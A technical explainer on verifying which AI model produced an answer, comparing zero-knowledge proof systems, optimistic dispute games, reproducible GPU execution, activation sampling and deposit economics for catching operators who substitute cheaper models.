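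Smart contracts avoid this by design. Ethereum works only with whole numbers, and the Internet Computer makes every machine in a group perform the same operations in the same order. Off the chain, a network that compared fingerprints of two answers would wrongly flag honest operators as cheating unless it made results reproducible or allowed for small differences. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 16 requests with randomness switched off, and the answers from each model matched word for word. But every request went to machines labelled as having the same type of graphics card, so the test did not show whether answers would match across different hardware.

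Splitting a model across machines can also cause outputs to disagree if the machines compress their messages by rounding the numbers. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam rounded each number to eight bits and asked for the capital of France, the model returned a numbered list of Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. Every machine had the correct weights, but the output was not what the model would normally produce. BloomBee uses lossless compression for this reason.

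### Usage and prices

The OpenRouter figures indicate that decentralised networks still carry little traffic, and most of their published prices come from the companies selling the service. Eigen Labs charges $0.165 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and $0.07 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It lists a "typical API" price exactly twice as high for each model but doesn't name the providers it compared. BeeNet charges $0.08 per million output tokens.

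Part of Darkbloom's discount may be temporary. During its public trial, Mac owners keep all the revenue from customers and also receive a monthly payment for staying online. For a Mac with 64 GB of memory, the payment is $18, as much as it would earn by generating 109 million tokens with Gemma 4.

Owners receive 70% of BeeNet's price, or $0.056 per million tokens, which leaves them a thin margin. Lin and Zhang estimate that a 350-watt card serving one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity for the same output, so its owner loses money. With batching at an assumed 400 tokens a second, the electricity cost falls to $0.019. These estimates assume electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and an owner who pays twice that would need about 280 tokens a second to cover the power bill. Cheap home inference therefore depends on a steady supply of customers for each machine.

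Splitting a model across a network is much more expensive if anyone has to pay for the hardware. Chen and colleagues price a rented GPU at $0.56 an hour. At that rate, BloomBee's three GPUs, which together produce 108 tokens a second, cost about $4.30 per million tokens, some 26 times Darkbloom's price for Gemma 4. Much of the gap comes from the models, since Gemma uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, while BloomBee's older LLaMA-30B uses all of them. Even so, a split network can compete on price only if its owners don't count the cost of their hardware.

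## Can a mathematical proof show which model produced an answer?

Audits that sample a service can reveal which model it usually runs, but the small lender and the smart contract need evidence about one particular answer, which a cryptographic proof can provide. The operator attaches a file to the answer, and anyone can use it to check that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. The person checking does not need to have the weights, rerun the model, or trust the operator or a chip maker. Such proofs still take a lot of computation to produce, and some cover less of an answer than their advertised speeds suggest.

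### From prompt to proof

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the statement to be proved as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where x is the prompt, ŷ is the answer and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The user sees x and ŷ, while θ stays secret. The operator carries out the first four steps below, and the user's software carries out the fifth.

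1. The operator commits to the weights, once per model. A common way is to hash small pieces of the weights, which turns each piece into a short string that changes unpredictably if the piece changes. The operator then hashes these strings in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment.
2. The operator replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, runs the model, and commits to the intermediate results as well.
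3. The operator proves that every matrix product in the run is correct. These products make up most of a language model's work.
4. The operator proves the remaining steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, by showing that each input and output appears together in a fixed table.
5. The user's software checks the proof against the published commitment, the prompt and the answer.

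The proof hides the weights from the user, but the operator still has to read the prompt to run the model and can therefore see the lender's loan applications.

The second step is necessary because machines can round floating-point sums differently even when their operators are honest, and a proof needs a rule with exactly one right answer. A weight of 0.734, for example, might become the whole number 47, with a note that the true value is 47/64. The proof systems then do their arithmetic modulo a large prime number p, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. This keeps the numbers short but makes fraud possible, because an equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic can be true modulo p, as 100 + 5 = 4 is when p = 101.

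*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open-weight models, prevents wraparound by proving limits on every quantity. Its arithmetic wraps around at the prime 2,130,706,433. A sum of 32,768 products of eight-bit numbers reaches at most about 537 million, so it cannot wrap.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Suppose the operator multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, and reports the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The user could repeat the multiplication, but a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 takes less computation. After receiving C, the user picks a random list of numbers, such as r = (1, 3), and multiplies both sides of the equation AB = C by it.

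- Br = (5×1 + 6×3, 7×1 + 8×3) = (23, 31)
- A(Br) = (1×23 + 2×31, 3×23 + 4×31) = (85, 193)
- Cr = (19×1 + 22×3, 43×1 + 50×3) = (85, 193)

The two results agree, as they must if C = AB. If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (85, 196) and the test would have failed.

Some false answers pass. If the operator had reported (46, 49) as the second row, the test would have given 46 + 147 = 193, because the errors of +3 and −1 cancel when the second entry of r is three times the first. But the operator has to commit to C before learning r. A false C has an error in at least one row. For any choice of the other entries of r, only one value of the entry that multiplies this error makes the row's errors cancel. That entry has p possible values, so a false C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, about one in two billion for Sable's prime. Sable reduces the risk much further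 by drawing its random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴.

The test also takes far less computation than the multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the test takes about 50 million.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds's test still requires the user to hold all three matrices, and the weights may be secret or too big to download. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement. It also replaces many equations with one random one, then repeatedly shrinks that equation until only a few numbers remain to check. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), it reduces the check of a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds.

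In the example, the user also mixes the two rows, using random numbers such as (2, 1). Mixing the rows of the product gives 2×85 + 1×193 = 363. Mixing the rows of A gives (5, 8), and Br is still (23, 31). The claim about the whole matrix product is now the single equation 5×23 + 8×31 = 363, which the operator proves as follows.

1. The operator draws a straight line through 5 and 8, f(t) = 5 + 3t, and another through 23 and 31, g(t) = 23 + 8t. Their values at t = 0 and t = 1 are the numbers in the sum.
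2. The operator sends the product of the two lines, h(t) = 115 + 109t + 24t².
3. The user checks that h(0) + h(1) = 115 + 248 = 363.
4. The user picks a random t, say 4, and calculates h(4) = 935.
5. The operator supplies f(4) = 17 and g(4) = 55, and the user checks that 17 × 55 = 935.

The number 17 is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and 55 is a weighted sum of the entries of B. The operator proves that both numbers match the commitments without showing the user the matrices. If the true total were not 363, the operator would have to send a false h in step 2 to pass step 3. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t, so checking at a random t would almost certainly expose the false h.

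Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the proof can start from the answer and work back to the prompt, passing one claim from layer to layer. Peng and colleagues say that so many systems use sumcheck because it fits layered networks in this way.

The user does not need to be online to pick the random numbers. The operator can derive each one by hashing all the messages sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Changing a message changes all the later numbers, so the operator cannot choose messages to fit numbers known in advance.

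### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck works well for addition and multiplication but poorly for exponentials and rounding. For those, the operator uses a public table that lists the correct output for every permitted input. Sable's table has 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million. The operator then has to prove that every input-output pair in the run comes from the table, without the user comparing them one by one.

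A method called LogUp does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the operator looked up 2, 3 and 2 again. The operator commits to how often each row occurs, and the user picks a random x and checks that

1/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 3) + 1/(x − 2) = 2/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 3).

At x = 5 both sides equal 7/6. If the operator had inserted a 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(x − 7), and no counts for the real rows could make the two sides match except at a few values of x. In practice each row is an input-output pair, combined into a single value using another random number, and the operator uses sumcheck to prove the long sums of fractions.

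LogUp can miss fraud when the numbers wrap around at p. If the operator used the same false value exactly p times, its fraction would be multiplied by p, which counts as zero, so the false value would not affect the sum. One sequence of 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than p. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups smaller than p and checks each group separately.

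### Four years of falling costs

In *The Cost of Intelligence* (January 2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues at the company Modulus Labs compared six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. They used the results to argue for a prover built specifically for AI. According to Solberg, by 2024 one such system, zkLLM, could prove a single inference by a language model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

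*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proved a GPT-2 computation in under 25 seconds, 279 and 185 times as fast as two earlier systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives the time as 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU, or about 0.68 seconds per token. The per-token figure appears to count input tokens, since a rival team describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single output token.

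The rival system in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every token of an answer. Generating text takes one run of the model per token, but once the text is finished, the operator can pass all of it through the model at once and prove that the model's choice at each position was the token that comes next. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma rate, a 500-token answer takes almost six minutes to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raised the maximum to 1,855 tokens a minute.

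Proving speeds then rose sharply in the second half of 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers the August launch of Attestable, which had raised $20 million. Attestable's system proves inference by Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, for texts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

Sable, from November, takes 92.5 seconds on a single GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of output from Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. Generating that many tokens with Gemma 4 26B would cost less than a tenth of a cent at the Darkbloom prices quoted earlier. Six cents is trivial for trading software about to sell a borrower's six-figure position, but it would multiply the price of ordinary chat many times.

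### FlashProve's speed

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. The team tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick stored at four-bit precision. Maverick is an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of them, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number. The prover also loads the weights in portions from ordinary memory, so one GPU is enough if the machine has about 290 GB of memory.

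*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 proves about 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, and 17 when it handles one. Each request can contain up to 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 English words, which the lender's bank statements alone could exceed. One full-length request takes about a minute to prove on its own, and a batch of 24 full-length requests takes nearly four minutes.

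Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is 18.78 MB and that checking it takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers only about 16 million requests, because the commitment hides the weights for a limited number of batches.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text. Reading takes much less GPU time per token than writing because the model can process all the tokens together. The multiple would be lower, though still large, if proving were compared with the full GPU time needed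 to write an answer.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 111 tokens a second counts all the tokens in each window, not just the output tokens checked. Solberg, whose Sable is a competing system, explains that under FlashProve's default policy each proof checks a single output token. The proof establishes that the given token was the committed model's top choice to follow the text in the 1,024-token window. It does not establish that the model wrote the preceding text. Twenty-four full windows contain 24,576 tokens and take about 221 seconds, which gives 111 tokens a second but only 24 checked output tokens, or about one every nine seconds.

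This is enough for a contract that needs only a one-word verdict, provided the word is a single token. A 500-token answer would need 500 separate proofs, which would total 9.4 GB and take about 77 minutes on an H100.

FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its looser standard accepts some tokens that the model would not have ranked first. How much of a cheaper model's output would pass depends on how loose the standard is and how often the two models agree.

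Greedy decoding always picks the token the model rates most likely. Most chat services instead pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that process. Sable does, using a random seed that depends on a number supplied by the user. If operators could choose the seed freely, they could rerun the model until it produced a convenient answer and then truthfully prove that the model had written it.

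Sable also proves that the answer ended where the model's rules required, whereas FlashProve accepts a reply that the operator cut short as if it were complete. This matters in cases like the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the sellers seem to have run the right model but cut back its reasoning.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models.

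| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Output checked by one proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 1.5 | one token | yes |
| DeepProve, one machine | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | every token | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | every token, the random choices and the stopping point | no |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | one token, or every token to a looser standard | yes |

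The speeds count all the text that passes through the model, and the hardware differs. FlashProve's model also uses about half as many weights per token as Sable's.

### The model that runs and the model in the proof

All four systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, and its answers differ from those of the floating-point original. FlashProve's version of Maverick ranks a different next token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7%. Many of these differences are harmless, since two words can be equally good. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems.

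The more serious difficulty arises if the operator serves customers answers from the fast floating-point model. Some of those answers will not match the whole-number version, and an honest operator will be unable to prove them. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden internal numbers. The operator can avoid both problems by serving the whole-number model itself, but this loses some accuracy and means giving up existing serving software built for floating-point arithmetic.

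Song's *FlashProve-Next* aims to prove the floating-point run directly. The operator commits to a record of the run, random challenges select some blocks of the computation, and the operator proves that each selected block is correct to within a rounding tolerance. If half the blocks fall outside that tolerance, each sample has a 50% chance of missing them, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even an operator who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting one such answer accepted.

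At the default setting, an operator could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315, spread over three categories, to 2,073, and proving then takes 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that real substitutions are cruder than this, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, with weaker security settings, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

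### What computers have checked about FlashProve

A proof system must accept honest proofs (completeness), practically never accept false claims (soundness), and reveal nothing about the model's secret weights (zero knowledge). FlashProve proves that its protocol meets all three conditions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument.

These theorems are about the protocol, but users rely on software that implements it. The team wrote two programs for checking proofs. Pogorelec explains that the one written in Lean is formally guaranteed to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so everyday users would run the other, written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they behave the same way, but they could still differ on a rare input.

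The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee. An error in it could not make a correct checker accept a false claim, so users are fairly safe from such errors. The operator is less safe, because the weights stay hidden only if the program adds its random masking properly.

Someone also has to read the Lean theorems and confirm that they state what users need. A valid theorem might cover only a single token, for example, when a customer thinks it covers the whole answer. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, but it supplies an interactive tool to help people compare them. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar exercise at Succinct, in which an AI model translated thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, considers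 the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review.

FlashProve comes from a centralised laboratory and needs no blockchain, but customers cannot currently request its proofs. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

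### Posting a proof to Ethereum

A smart contract that relies on a proof has to receive and check it. Ethereum charges data-heavy transactions 40 gas per nonzero byte, so an 18.78 MB proof would use about 751 million gas, enough to fill twelve and a half blocks at 60 million gas each. Ethereum caps the gas each transaction can use, so the operator would have to split the proof across at least 45 transactions. Publishing them would take two and a half minutes even if nobody else were using the network. At one gwei per unit of gas, this would cost 0.75 ether. Ethereum also sells cheaper temporary storage, but contracts can read only a fingerprint of the data kept there.

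Checking the proof would use much more gas than posting it. The 21 seconds of work on one processor thread is very roughly 60 billion elementary steps. At 3 gas per step, that is 180 billion gas, which would fill 3,000 blocks and take ten hours.

Operators can get around this with recursion, which means proving that a proof is valid. The operator runs the checking program on an ordinary computer, then creates a second proof showing that the program accepted the first. Checking a proof takes far less work than running a language model, so the second proof can be smaller, and the operator can repeat the process. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion for a version of the DeepSeek model, with proofs that stay the same size however large the computation.

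The last layer is often a Groth16 proof, one of the six kinds that Cao and colleagues tested. It is only a few hundred bytes long, and Ethereum has built-in operations for the elliptic-curve calculations that check it. The main calculation costs 45,000 gas plus 34,000 for each of four components, or 181,000. Other charges bring the whole transaction to between 200,000 and 300,000 gas, about 0.0002 to 0.0003 ether at the same fee. That is more than two thousand times cheaper than posting the original proof.

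Compressing the proof also takes computation, mostly to prove hashing. Solberg has cut Sable's checking program from 17.8 million basic hash operations to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof. Proving those 4.2 million operations would take about 12 seconds at the measured 2.8 microseconds each, but the rest of Sable's recursive layer does not exist yet.

The contract also needs the prompt and the answer, or only their fingerprints if the prompt is private. It can still pay out on a wrong answer when the proof is valid.

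### Which cryptography has to hold

FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hash functions. They are secure only if nobody can find two sets of data with the same hash, since an operator who could might commit to one model and open the commitment as another. They also derive their challenges from hashes, so the hashes must be as unpredictable as random numbers. Under these assumptions, Solberg calculates that a false claim has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing one of Sable's checks. The Lean theorems about FlashProve presumably rest on similar assumptions, in which case they would not reveal a flaw in the hash function itself.

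Other systems use elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself k times is easy even when k is enormous, but working out k from the result is infeasible for today's computers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes such a commitment as a weighted sum of millions of points. Anyone who recovered the hidden relations between the points could open the commitment to false values. A large quantum computer could recover them with a method known since the 1990s. Hash functions lack the structure this method exploits, so Anthropic expects FlashProve to withstand quantum computers.

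The security of many elliptic-curve systems also depends on how their public parameters were generated. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a prototype of this kind, warns that whoever generates the parameters may know a trapdoor, a secret number that would let them forge proofs. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Hash-based commitments don't need this ceremony.

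A hash-based proof loses part of this advantage if the operator wraps it in Groth16 to save gas. The contract then checks only the outer proof, so anyone who could break the elliptic curve or knew the trapdoor could forge a proof it would accept without having a valid inner proof.

A mathematical weakness in elliptic curves would expose the systems that use them to attack, even if nobody built a large quantum computer. The newer US post-quantum standards do not use elliptic curves. One of them, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. This is mildly reassuring for hash-based proofs, although FlashProve and Sable use different hash functions from those in the standard.

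If elliptic curves turned out to be weak, forged AI proofs would be a minor part of the damage on Ethereum. Ordinary accounts also use elliptic-curve signatures to authorise payments, so a thief who could forge those signatures could empty the accounts.

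## Can re-running and spot-checking keep operators honest?

A FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as passing the same text through the model, so several systems check answers by running the model again instead. To save money, they do this only when somebody objects or only for a random sample of answers. The operator puts up a deposit and loses it if the second run exposes a false answer.

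### Settling a dispute in thirty rounds

Optimistic verification comes from Arbitrum and similar systems, which process ordinary transactions off Ethereum to save gas. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI models. A disputed answer goes through the following steps.

1. The operator locks up a deposit, runs the model and posts the result on the chain.
2. Anyone else with a deposit can run the same model on the same prompt. If the results differ, this challenger opens a dispute before the challenge window closes.
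3. The two sides agree on how the computation started and disagree on how it ended. The challenger posts its state at the halfway point, and the operator accepts or rejects it.
4. If the operator accepts, the first error must be in the second half, and otherwise it must be in the first. The two sides halve the disputed part again and again until one step remains.
5. The smart contract runs that step and penalises whoever was wrong. A side that stops replying also loses.

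Suppose the computation is to double the number 1 eight times. The correct results are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, but the operator gets 65 at the sixth step and ends with 260. The challenger gives 16 as the fourth result and the operator agrees, so the error comes later. The challenger gives 64 as the sixth result and the operator disagrees. They agree that the fifth result is 32. The contract doubles 32, gets 64 and rules against the operator.

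Eight steps take three rounds, and a billion steps take 30, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A 500-token answer from a model with eight billion weights involves about eight trillion multiplications and additions, which take 43 rounds. If every message goes into the next Ethereum block, 30 rounds take 12 minutes.

The state of a real computation is everything in the machine's memory, so the two sides post only its Merkle root. The contract receives the few bytes that the disputed step uses, with hashes showing that they belong to the agreed root. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that the contract can ignore the earlier steps because both sides already agree on them.

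A contract can run only very simple steps, so Conway and colleagues translate the model's program into basic instructions for a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose behaviour the contract can imitate. This machine has at most 4 GB of memory and cannot use a GPU, while the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model in their example takes up about 26 GB. They therefore divide the dispute into two stages. The two sides first run the model at close to normal speed to find the disputed operation, such as one matrix product. They then run only that operation in the virtual machine, which loads data as needed. A zero-knowledge proof lets the contract check that the second stage starts from the state agreed in the first.

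### What a challenger needs

In this design, one honest checker is enough, however many others collude, as long as that checker examines the answer. Conway and colleagues show how quickly the protection grows with an example of ten potential checkers, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest. The probability that at least one is honest is 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰). This calculation assumes that the checkers are independent, so ten checkers who all work for one company are no better than one.

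The challenger needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot challenge answers from a model whose weights are secret. The challenger also needs the prompt, and *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* notes that this creates a privacy problem. To benefit from opML, the small lender would have to show its customers' loan applications to strangers. Challengers must also pay for hardware and gas, and put up a deposit.

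The chain must then accept the challenge before the challenge window closes. If validators keep the challenger's transactions out until then, the false answer stands. Conway and colleagues assume this will not happen and leave it to other methods to prevent it.

Finally, the user has to wait, typically for seven days according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, which proposes a rival system. Attackers can extend the wait by opening one groundless dispute after another, though each costs them a deposit. Conway and colleagues argued in 2024 that optimistic verification could still be faster than a proof for large models. At the time, proving one run of a language model with a million weights took around 80 minutes. Sable now proves 4,096 tokens from a model 32,000 times as large in about a minute and a half, so this advantage has largely disappeared.

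### Making different GPUs agree

Re-running catches cheats only if honest machines get the same result, but ordinary GPUs often round their sums differently. Conway and colleagues avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic, or software that emulates floating-point arithmetic the same way on every machine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) keeps the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic but runs the operations in a fixed order.

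Their library, RepOps, does this for each operation in a model. Every number in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many of these sums at once but adds the terms of each in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, because chips calculate them in different ways.

The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with one billion weights and 98% longer for one with eight billion. On the T4, a smaller GPU, the one-billion model took 218% longer. Arun and colleagues ran these tests with 32-bit numbers. Operators usually serve models at 16 bits or fewer, which is faster, so the slowdown compared with ordinary service would have been greater.

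Verde itself is the procedure for settling disputes. The customer gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, the providers compare hashes to find the first step where they diverged, and then find the first operation within that step whose results differ. A referee, who may be the customer, recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If two providers each take 98% longer than an ordinary run, together they use about four times as much GPU time as that run, which is still far less than a FlashProve proof requires.

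Verde finds the correct answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them lie, the referee accepts one of their false answers. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers who are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre. They leave using a smart contract as the referee to future work, partly because Ethereum has no floating-point arithmetic.

### What Gensyn has in production

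Gensyn, the company behind Verde, now distributes RepOps as part of its Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). Version 0.8.0 runs open-weight models of up to 72 billion weights, if necessary across several GPUs in one machine, and also supports 16-bit numbers. Gensyn says in its documentation that the reproducible mode is slightly slower than the others, and in its April 2026 release notes that it cut the mode's overhead threefold.

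EigenAI claims that its competing service produces identical outputs on repeated runs and slows inference by less than 2%, as Wang (2026) reported in *EigenAI Launches Bit-Exact Deterministic AI Inference on Mainnet*. That figure is comparable with Gensyn's only if both systems cover the same range of hardware, since reproducing an output on one type of GPU is much easier than reproducing it across several.

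REE attaches a receipt to each answer, containing hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville distinguish validating a receipt from verifying it. Validation only checks that the hashes match the receipt's contents, so it would pass an invented answer with correctly calculated hashes. Verification reruns the whole job, so it would catch the invented answer.

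Version 0.8.0 of REE changed some results for texts longer than 256 tokens, so an honest operator's receipt from an earlier version may fail. A contract that takes deposits from operators would have to specify the exact version. REE also includes proprietary components, which both the operator and the checker download from Gensyn. If one of these contained an error or a back door, both runs could produce the same wrong output.

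Gensyn uses REE in Delphi, a prediction market it launched in April 2026. Each market's creator picks a model before the market opens, and the model's weights stay fixed from then on, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Creators can also choose a faster model that runs outside REE, which Gensyn's *Building Delphi* presents as trading verifiability for speed.

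Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that even with REE, the creator first looks up the relevant facts by hand and adds them to the prompt. If the creator enters the wrong rainfall figure for a bet on the weather, everyone who re-runs the model will reproduce the same wrong verdict.

It is unclear how far Delphi uses Verde's dispute procedure. Gensyn describes the scoring as "anchored by Verde" on an undated page, but according to the current documentation, users should verify a receipt by rerunning the full job.

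### Comparing the model's internal numbers

Other methods accept small rounding differences instead of eliminating them. They record some of the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and compare them with those the advertised model should produce.

TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the last layer after every 32 tokens and encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial. A 500-token answer therefore needs 16 records totalling about 4 KB, compared with 9.4 GB for the 500 FlashProve proofs that would cover it. The checker runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the activations with the records to detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. But the checker needs the weights and a large GPU, and *VeriLLM* objects that somebody has to trust whoever does the re-run.

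*VeriLLM* also re-runs the model but spreads the work among the network's own machines. An operator signs a Merkle root of the activations, and a public random draw then selects the verifiers and the positions they must report. The verifiers commit to their numbers before seeing anyone else's. A contract compares the results, using tolerances based on measured differences between real GPUs. The paper considers threats that include operators using smaller or compressed models, stopping runs early and making up activations. The final judgement is reliable only if most verifiers in the whole network are honest, a stronger assumption than opML's, which requires only one honest checker.

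The paper estimates that verification takes about 1% as much computing as inference, because a verifier only has to read the finished answer, not write it. But its formula divides the prompt's length by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For a 3,000-token loan application and a 500-token answer, it gives 86%. The formula is too crude to predict the real figure, because it ignores how much faster GPUs read text than write it. Still, the saving must shrink as prompts get longer, since the operator and the verifier both have to read the whole prompt.

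*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) checks outputs without re-running the model. The operator commits to the activations in every layer, and the checker asks for selected numbers from the layers that matter most to the output. The operator then proves that these numbers match the commitment. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the operator's running time, while checking took 0.12% of inference time and needed no GPU. In tests with attacks designed to evade detection, the method was up to 48% more robust than the best earlier one. However, the chance of accepting a false answer depends on which parts the checker samples. The method also uses elliptic curves and needs a trusted setup, and a leak of the secret values from that setup could allow forged proofs.

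Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also sample a committed record. Their checker follows a few random paths from the output back to the input and asks the operator to reveal the numbers along them. This cuts the time to produce evidence from minutes to milliseconds. Three of the paper's seven authors work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

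They tried three ways of faking the record, using Llama 2 with seven billion weights and ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One attack searched step by step for activations that would fit a false answer, another worked backwards from the answer, and the third swapped the model's final scores. All three were detected.

A single check of this kind can miss a cheat, but repeated checks are more likely to catch one. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a substituted model, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. That would be enough to expose a host that cheats its customers every day, but it would not protect a contract that makes one large payment.

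### What can hide within the tolerance

Any tolerance wide enough to accept rounding differences between honest operators' GPUs also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. An operator could retrain a model so lightly that, on most prompts, its activations change less than they would from rounding. Anchuri and colleagues' argument for their method relies on dissimilar models leaving clearly different records, so the method offers less protection against a close copy.

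Operators can also exploit near ties between words. Suppose a model must answer "approve" or "decline", and the two words have almost equal scores. If the tolerance covers the difference, the operator can pick the more profitable answer and blame rounding. This would rarely matter in a long summary, but it could decide whether a contract seizes a borrower's collateral. Bit-exact software removes the choice because it allows only one result.

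An operator can also have a cheaper model write the answer and then run that answer through the advertised model. The activations will be genuine because the advertised model did process those words, even though it did not choose them. Reading takes much less compute than writing, so the operator still saves money. Baser and colleagues warn that their commitment checks "do not establish provenance". A checker must also confirm that the advertised model would have picked each word. That is fairly simple under greedy decoding, but if the model picks words partly at random, the checker also needs control over the random seed, as in Sable.

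### How large the deposit must be

An operator who expects only occasional checks will compare the savings from cheating with the likely penalty. Suppose that cheating on one answer gains g, that an audit catches it with probability q, and that a caught operator loses both the gain and a deposit S. On average, cheating then earns (1 − q)g and costs qS, so honesty pays when

S > g(1 − q)/q.

| Gain from one false answer | Deposit at 1% audits | Deposit at 10% | Deposit at 50% |
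|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 99 cents | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| $100 | $9,900 | $900 | $100 |
| $1 million | $99 million | $9 million | $1 million |

A network can easily require a 99-cent deposit from an operator who might save a cent by running a smaller model. But no ordinary operator would lock up $99 million to sell a one-cent answer, even if that answer controlled a million-dollar payment.

The formula also assumes that a caught operator has to give back the gain. Lin and Zhang assume that the operator keeps it, which is more realistic when a contract has already paid out. The deposit must then be at least g/q, which is $1 in the first case and $100 million in the second. If audits also miss one cheat in ten, the $100 million rises to $111 million.

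For large payments, raising q makes more sense than raising S. A contract could require a check of every such answer before releasing the money, and if the check were fully reliable, a cheat would have nothing to gain. Checking an answer with a Sable proof would cost about six cents, far less than the interest on a $99 million deposit.

Deposits also have to account for operators who cheat several times before the first audit result arrives. An operator with the 99-cent deposit might cheat on a hundred answers in that time. On average, 99 of these cheats succeed and earn 99 cents. The chance of being caught at least once is 63%, so the expected loss of the deposit is only 63 cents, leaving an expected profit of 36 cents.

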